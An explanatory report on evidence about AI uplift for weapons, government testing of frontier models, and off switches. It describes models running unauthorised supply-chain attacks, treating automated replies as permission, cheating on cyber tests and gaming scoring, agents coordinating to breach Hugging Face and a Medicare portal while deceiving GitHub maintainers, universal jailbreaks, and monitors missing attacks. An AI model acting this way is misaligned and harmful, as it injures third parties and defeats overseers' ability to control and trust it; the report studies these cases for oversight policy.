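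Overall, their odds of answering correctly were 4.16 times as high as those of novices with the internet alone. The 95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87, lies well above 1. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is more than a threefold improvement but less dramatic than the odds ratio can make it sound.

One of the sets was a virology test about experiments that have gone wrong. It tests understanding more than the ability to find information, because the right answer depends on diagnosing a particular failure. Novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with models, while experts without AI scored 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so their score may understate their ability. The novices didn't get the most out of the models either. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own.

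In the one set with no improvement, everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, and the novices with models scored 53% against 58% for the others, a difference too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper changed the task from searching for information to reading it. If so, the models helped in other sets partly by finding the right source, which sceptics think anyone can already do. But that set was also flawed, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, some models refused to answer, and the models did not receive the paper. In the trial as a whole, responses from people with models also corrected major errors more often, which better searching would not easily explain.

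Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the people with access to models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. That is worrying, although the figure doesn't measure how many of their questions a safeguard should have stopped.

The Amazon study, by Gupta and colleagues, tested planning again, this time with far more people. It had 527 non-experts write hypothetical plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group had only internet search, a second had an unreleased model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. The study counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revisions.

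Only the radiological plans passed this test, and the biological ones showed the least effect. The chemical results show why a control group matters. Expert graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical plans, so anyone who had read only the model's answers would probably have thought it dangerous. But people using the model did not write materially better plans than people using a search engine.

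Before wider release, Amazon then added training data and filters aimed at the radiological problem, tested the model again, and found that it no longer crossed the thresholds. Amazon was studying its own model, and the study's strict criteria make false alarms rare but missed effects more likely. The study still shows that a test before release can find something worth fixing, but not that a government had to order the test.

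### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on whether people can put information to use. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, without a teacher. Their five tasks simulated the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and three of them formed the core of that process. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

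Four people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five people without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

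Some of the more detailed results suggested that the models helped. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, which they had registered in advance.

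Participants also had good reason to be disappointed with the models. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice can't easily spot such errors and may discover them only after an experiment has failed. People who used the models more did no better in the cell culture task, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching someone do a delicate task may teach more than reading even a good description of it.

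The UK's AI Security Institute has reported stronger effects. Non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus if they had a model as well as the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Writing a workable protocol is easier than carrying it out. The institute also found that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but five of Hong's novices did so without one. Transformer gives no group sizes or uncertainty interval, so the fivefold figure is hard to compare with the laboratory trial.

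The results look less contradictory when arranged by what people had to produce.

| Trial | Participants | What they produced | Effect of having a model | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Researched answers | +0.88 and +0.25 points out of 10 | Not significant after correction |
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | 15 teams | Plans | No significant difference | p = 0.64 |
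| Anthropic's trial, 2025 | Groups of 8–10 | Plans | "Significantly greater" performance, according to Anthropic | Very small groups |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 527 non-experts | Plans | Material in one of four domains | Had to pass tests of significance and size |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Solutions to problems on a screen | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high | 2.63 to 6.87 |
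| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without | Ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

### Why the laboratory result does not settle the matter

The pooled estimate from Hong and colleagues is useful because it makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models raised a novice's chance of success on a typical task by more than about 2.6 times. Claims at the time that chatbots were turning amateurs into virologists were exaggerated.

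But the researchers had planned for far more people to finish, about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group. At the rates they saw, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds but only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling, so it would probably have missed a doubling, which most officials would want to know about.

The models have also changed. Participants mostly used systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, which were more than a year old by late 2026. The researchers note that newer specialised systems make fewer of the errors that held participants back, and they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Still, better models may not help novices much more. Mid-2025 models already outscored experts on written tests, but that advantage did not carry over to laboratory work.

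A trial of novices also reveals little about trained people, who can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers before acting on them. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* addresses such users and states that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors, although Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is the developer's own judgment and deserves less weight than an independent trial. If it is right, however, the argument that the information is already legally available misses the problem, because the model could help even actors who could already find the published literature and hire people who understood it.

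### What an internet-only control group leaves out

The control groups in these trials use the internet without AI, which is gradually becoming harder to do. Zhang and colleagues had to tell participants how to avoid the AI summaries in Google's results, and Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the network. This comparison is right for someone who wants to know what AI as a whole has added, but wrong for a reviewer deciding whether to allow one more model.

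Suppose people solve 5% of a set of problems with the internet, 17% with models already on the market and 20% with a new model. A trial with an internet-only control group would show a gain of 15 percentage points from the new model. Releasing it would add only three, because people could already reach 17% without it. Including a third group that uses existing models would allow researchers to measure both gains. Anthropic took a step toward this by comparing Opus 4 with earlier models. The dispute over Fable 5 (discussed below) also raised the question of how much a new model adds to what existing models provide.

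Comparing each model only with the last one has its own danger, because every developer can say its release adds just three points, and after five releases the total has gone up by 15 without anyone having judged that increase acceptable. The comparison also depends on how people access the older models, since a new open-weight model may add risk even if a hosted one already has the same abilities.

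Other features of the trials raise or lower the estimates. Hong's participants could not post questions on a forum or message a friend who knew some biology. People outside a trial can, and that help would improve the internet-only group's results and perhaps shrink the gap. Several trials used models without their normal safeguards, so they measured what a model can do rather than what an ordinary customer would get from it. On the other hand, the volunteers were recruited to attempt the tasks, so trials of this design cannot detect whether a model makes people more willing to try something they would otherwise have thought hopeless.

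Time is a problem for any review body that wants to rely on this evidence. The laboratory work in Hong's trial lasted eight weeks, and the results appeared about six months later. Within the American framework's 30 days, officials could run an on-screen test but could not repeat the laboratory trial. They would have to infer practical danger from the kind of test that has overstated it before. Britain has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. One of its two aims is to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. A permanent laboratory could at least keep trials running between model releases.

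## What government testers have found

Government testers do much of their work on computers, where a result can come within days. The two main bodies are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's CAISI. AISI's then director, Adam Beaumont, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025.

A test can measure a model's abilities, lead someone to fix a weakness, or change a release. Only a fix or a changed release is direct evidence that the test did some good.

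### How well models can hack

AISI's best-known results come from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack, from first looking around to controlling the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

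AISI's test range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The score may be too low, since the model was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on the amount of text it could process.

The ranges did not stay difficult for long. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* covers the May results, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* covers the December results.

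| AISI's report | Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower (industrial equipment) | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
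| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that ran to the end |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with much stronger protection and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

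Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists major caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were there to respond, and the models had only one narrow goal. A faulty router setting also let them start closer to their target than AISI had intended.

All these tests measured a capability, and there is no clear public evidence that any of them changed a model or its release. They were mainly useful as warnings to others. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as outdated. Following this advice may well make organisations safer, but it came late, because GPT-6 Astra had been out since September.

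AISI has also measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which bears on the argument about foreign competition. In summer 2026 it found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In July AISI and CAISI jointly assessed another open-weight model, Kimi K3, and found that it too trailed the leading American closed models.

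These tests could not have affected the release of models people had already downloaded. But they suggest that blocking an American model would give defenders a head start of roughly four to seven months, if the gap holds.

### What a model does without being asked

Before GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September 2026, AISI tested whether it would attack targets that nobody had told it to attack. AISI looked in particular for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people install.

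GPT-6 Astra completed an attack of this kind, outside the scope of its task, in 29.2% of simulated runs. Its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

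The attacks did not involve any real systems, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, which AISI considers the main limitation of these results.

In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%, according to company figures quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also describes the newer model as significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions while browsing or doing office work.

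Both sets of results could be right, because the tasks were different. But someone who had seen only OpenAI's figures would have expected GPT-6 Astra to do better than its predecessor in AISI's simulation, and it did much worse. This is strong evidence that outside testers can learn things that a developer's own tests miss.

This case is weaker evidence that outside testing changes what developers do. AISI had measured how the model behaved, and OpenAI released it anyway, with its filters on. The company evidently knew about the problem, because Socket notes that the safety report OpenAI published with the model describes independent tests in which GPT-6 Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks.

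### Weaknesses that testers helped to repair

The clearest examples of repairs date from 2025. That July, CAISI experts examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse websites and use a computer for a customer, and found two security flaws. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have used them to control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on websites where the customer had logged in.

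At first CAISI thought nobody could exploit the flaws. It then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

CAISI had seen the product early, but it carried out these attacks on the version that OpenAI had already released. The test led to a fix but did not change the release. This gives sceptics some support, because it shows that a company can quickly repair a product after launch, at least if it hosts the product itself.

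From May to August 2025, AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, before and after the launch of ChatGPT Agent, and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. Some reports led to engineering changes, and others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules or trained its filters. One group of faults would have let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation.

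Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its classifiers, programs that screen conversations for attempts to misuse a model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment. Anthropic patched some of them individually. After the testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many different requests, the company restructured its safeguards so that similar attacks would also fail.

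The companies might have found some of these faults without help. OpenAI was already doing a lot of other testing, including more than 5,000 hours on its biological safeguards, yet it acknowledges that outside experts help it spot "issues we might otherwise miss". In the worked example above, review was worthless if the reviewer never found what the developer had missed. The 2025 repairs suggest that reviewers do find flaws that developers miss, at least when they look for jailbreaks and security flaws. The repairs don't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many flaws everyone missed.

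These accounts come from companies and institutes that would like the work to look successful. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* is independent, but it relies heavily on the companies' posts. The testers had help that an attacker would not get, including details of the safeguards, models with protections removed, and accounts that OpenAI had agreed not to ban. By the end of AISI's work, developing a universal jailbreak set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried it. The public was therefore less exposed than the number of flaws suggests.

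Repairs also do not stay effective forever. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, although the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Two months later, AISI announced an automated technique that could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

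OpenAI concluded that ongoing collaboration can be more valuable than one-off evaluations before launch. Its experience supports this, since CAISI's most useful discovery came after release and AISI's came from months of repeated attempts. A law requiring a single test before release could leave out much of what made the voluntary work valuable.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

The clearest case of tests stopping a release involved a developer's own tests. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. Reuters relayed the Wall Street Journal's report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the kind of behaviour that AISI had found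 in GPT-6 Astra. AISI published that finding on 28 September, the same day the Journal reported the cancellation, but the timing does not show that AISI's finding led to the decision.

OpenAI had also discovered how dangerous GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities could be. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out "critical" capabilities, a category in its own safety policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company later investigated further and concluded that the model had reached that level.

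Opponents of a review body can reasonably cite GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI found the fault and cancelled the release at its own expense, although no law required it to ask permission. It had good commercial reasons, since customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions, and a company whose model breaks into a stranger's computer may end up in court. A government reviewer might only have repeated OpenAI's tests.

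But the cancellation also shows that OpenAI had a decision to make before release. It could presumably have offered GPT-6.1 Astra as a hosted model and switched it off as soon as problems appeared. It chose not to, which suggests it did not think being able to switch this model off was enough.

That leaves the question of who should make the decision. OpenAI's tests caught the problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, but its tests of GPT-6 Astra had been much more reassuring than AISI's. A developer with less money, or with a rival close behind, might have released GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also decided after a summer of embarrassing accidents, while politicians were discussing new rules, so it is unclear what it would have done under less scrutiny.

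There is no equally clear example of an AISI or CAISI test that stopped a release. CAISI retested Anthropic's Fable 5, but the government had already intervened by then (discussed below).

### Time, access and faulty tests

Testers need time to prepare tests as well as to run them. A typical GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, well within the 30 days that the American framework allows, but AISI needed five months to build the range. Testers therefore have to design their hardest tests before they know what the next model can do. AISI's failed prediction about Zero Energy shows how difficult that is.

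Short tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. AISI has found that agents score higher when testers let them use more computing power, so a reviewer with little time or a small budget may underestimate the danger.

Both institutes depend on developers to give them models voluntarily. For AISI, however, the developers' goodwill turned out not to be enough.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the American government had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* attributes the story to Politico, and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint's *White House wants US government review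 of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* cites an American official who said the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners.

Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice within a month. AISI might still test such a model later, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that this would be too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

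AISI kept access to some models. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. On 1 December it published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI was evidently giving it new models that autumn, though not necessarily before release.

A British testing mandate would solve only part of this problem. Parliament could require a company to submit a model before selling it in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there. The repairs of 2025 also depended on much more than a copy of the model. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the companies with sharing internal tools and details of their safeguards. OpenAI's staff met AISI's testers about once a week. A company that resented being tested could obey the law while offering far less help.

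The tests are sometimes faulty. In July 2026, AISI reported finding models cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by a shortcut may get a score that is a poor measure of the skill being tested. In a related problem, the router fault in Zero Energy led models to skip part of the break-in. AISI disclosed both problems, and neither did much harm while its results were only advisory. If a reviewer could block releases, the same kind of mistake could keep a sound model off the market, and the developer would need a way to challenge the result.

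### When testing causes harm

A model tested without its safeguards is more dangerous than the version ordinary customers use. In 2026, several such tests reached real people and organisations.

One of the accidents happened during AISI's own testing. From 25 to 28 July, AISI ran 122 attempts at two of its cyber challenges, using seven models. It later found 19 occasions on which agents had taken unauthorised action on the live internet, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

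The agents set up fake identities on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and tried to deceive software maintainers there. AISI reported that the attempts failed and that it knew of no real harm. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents left behind and notify the users they had contacted, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

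AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so they had not escaped. OpenAI reports that nobody had explicitly told them how they could and could not use that access. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, called the result "entirely unsurprising", since AISI had also turned off the models' cyber filters.

AISI said it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour. That is partly true, and AISI later found information from earlier incidents valuable in assessing GPT-6 Astra. But the people on GitHub had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

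Anthropic's accidents had more serious consequences. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during its cyber evaluations, because a setup mistake had left a third party's test environment connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), reported that the evaluations dated back to April and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

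OpenAI had similar problems. Axios reports that Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, found that a mistake had let some of these models onto the internet. They then hacked a live site that had the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. In June, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health data portal and reached files that were not public. Australian officials did not disclose this until 23 September. The July breach of Hugging Face, discussed below, also began in an OpenAI evaluation.

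A rule that applied only at release would not have prevented these accidents, because they happened during testing. A mandate could make them more common, since more institutes would be running models without safeguards, a risk the worked example leaves out. But several of the accidents began with ordinary mistakes, such as an open internet connection or incomplete instructions, which an inspector could look for without knowing much about the model. A review body might therefore prevent some harm by checking how developers and their contractors run tests, as well as testing models itself.

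AISI has since made its own testing more secure, and it ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access in July so that the agents could download tools and work in conditions closer to those of a human attacker.

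## How off switches have worked in real incidents

A company can switch off a model that it hosts, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it quickly withdrew Fable 5 after a government order (discussed below). An off switch prevents harm only if people notice the problem and act in time. How long they take to find out what the model did also matters, because stolen passwords and hidden accounts can keep causing trouble after the model has stopped.

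Two incidents from the summer of 2026, both involving OpenAI's agents, have dates precise enough to measure how long each of these steps took. They are a biased sample, because an incident is unlikely to get a long public report if someone stops the agent within a minute.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, with the models' cyber filters off. Some tasks turned out to be impossible, and many agents tried to cheat.

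Three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

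Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices some of this around the same time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service, and takes it offline |
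| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI gets another alert at 12:03 UTC and starts stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
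| 23 July | OpenAI has shut down all known work with the main model's family and locked away the weights |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version that it had missed |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, and cut off the agents about two days after they got in. By then they had run their own commands on 41 of its servers, taken passwords and keys, and copied four private code repositories. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, including the preparations. The break-in happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend slowed its response.

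Hugging Face could shut the attackers out of its systems, but it could not switch off the model behind the attack because it didn't know whose model it was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the model might have been a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one. Even a government with the legal power to order a shutdown would not have known which company to contact.

OpenAI took much longer. Eight days passed between the break-in and the alert that led it to stop the test, and that alert was about an attack on OpenAI's own systems. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), it discovered its own role three days later, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked because of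 the attack.

After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took five hours and 34 minutes to begin shutting down the test. That may be quick for a company, but in that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a server they were not supposed to reach. OpenAI then took ten days to find and stop the last version of the main model. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explains that powerful AI systems have no single off switch because they run on many computers at once.

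OpenAI began stopping the test six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, so the off switch prevented none of the harm to Hugging Face, although it probably prevented further damage inside OpenAI. Chance may have done more to limit the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended around the start of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator METR identified, and METR doesn't know why.

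### Warnings that came before the breach

If detection began with the alert of 27 June, OpenAI had two weeks' warning before the break-in and took 22 days to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realize how significant the agents' messages to each other were.

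Sceptics of review bodies can reasonably reply that the off switch worked and that the people in charge of it needed better information. OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Staff who get a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

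That would be a big improvement if the estimate is right, but OpenAI made the estimate after learning exactly what to look for. Even 30 minutes can be a long time. On 11 July, agents were sharing working Hugging Face credentials 26 minutes after they first extracted data. Monitors also miss attacks. According to Axios, when Anthropic tested its own monitoring, the monitors missed half of 40 specially designed simulated attacks in all ten attempts and caught only eight of the 40 every time.

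### Finding out what happened

OpenAI's account kept changing after the shutdown. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the more capable of the two models involved as "pre-release" and reported that the agents had been trying to steal the test's solutions. A week later it said that this model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that it had found the agents had also used four accounts on other online services. In late August METR concluded that the agents had been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring system, and less to get the answers.

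These reports came out 38 days after OpenAI began stopping the test, and important questions remained. METR's researchers could not run the main model themselves, because OpenAI had locked it away even from its own researchers. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires being able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data. Locking up a dangerous model is sensible, but it can make it harder to find out why the model was dangerous, so investigators need a secure way to use it.

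### The Australian Medicare portal

The Australian case went unnoticed for much longer. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered the health data portal described above, which serves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing its agents' past activity because of the Hugging Face incident. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent got in.

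The time from access to detection was therefore between six and eleven weeks. The agent had almost certainly finished its work long before anyone knew about it, so the time from detection to shutdown is not a meaningful figure, and even a perfect off switch would have made no difference by August.

Finding out sooner would still have helped officials, who apparently had no reason until 10 September to check what else the agent had reached or to close the gap it had used. The harm seems to have been modest, but OpenAI might have been just as slow to notice something worse. Anthropic's three break-ins during outside evaluations, described above, also went undisclosed for months.

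### Models already running inside a laboratory

OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Only a few OpenAI employees used it, for research. A law requiring a government test before every public release would therefore not have covered it. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) makes a similar point about the voluntary checks that American companies have accepted, which would not stop a model still in testing.

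GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, was already available to customers, but the copies that attacked Hugging Face ran without the filters and instructions OpenAI adds to its commercial products. In OpenAI's later experiments, adding the standard ChatGPT setup could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it. Even a careful reviewer who examined only the commercial version could therefore have approved it.

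The trouble also began before testing. Agents were already leaving each other messages during training in May, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded them for getting around restrictions. A review at the end of training would have come too late to prevent this behavior, although a good test might have revealed it.

A review could cover internal use, but the reviewer would need access while the developer was still training and testing the model. Requiring permission for every experiment would be impractical, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this one set of tests. It would be easier to inspect how developers run their tests and to require them to report failures.

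### Why nobody can recall published weights

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it on a machine that never contacts the developer, so the developer has no account to close or connection to cut. A developer could build in a shutdown command, but the user controls the software around the model and could remove the command. A hosted model has the same problem if someone steals its weights.

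Governments have weaker options, such as ordering websites to remove the file or telling cloud companies not to run the model for customers. The cloud restriction would be a real obstacle for the largest models, which need expensive hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with valid authorisation. Such chips might make it possible to stop an open-weight model, but the countries with access to advanced chips would have to cooperate, and older chips would still work without permission.

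The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. The gap could be larger or smaller for a particular skill, though AISI's cyber tests suggested a similar four to seven months. If the estimate holds, a dangerous ability that first appears in a hosted model will be available about four months later in an open model, which nobody can recall, so the off switch is most useful during those months.

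Open weights can help those defenders too. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack using leading hosted models, but the models' filters blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. A switch that could disable every copy of GLM-5.2 could have disabled Hugging Face's copy during the investigation.

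### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its role, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives to require off switches. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would have the Department of Homeland Security enforce the requirement through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

The bill covers a company if it meets three conditions:

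- it operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices;
- it offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar;
- it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

These conditions leave large gaps. A developer that only publishes weights would probably not be covered, since it doesn't offer a hosted service. On a literal reading, a new model might not be covered either, because it earned nothing the year before. The department could close both gaps, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

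Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from running, cut off all its users or suspend particular accounts. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. Such incidents include a model sabotaging an order to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. They also include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

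After a covered incident, the department could order the company to restrict or shut down the system. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but that request would not suspend the order. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the rules on emergency orders.

The 15-day rule would have changed little at Hugging Face, because OpenAI went public one day after identifying its role. It might have sped up the warning to Australia, depending on when in August OpenAI learned of the access. But the 15 days begin only when the company knows about an incident, so the rule doesn't directly shorten the weeks before anyone notices.

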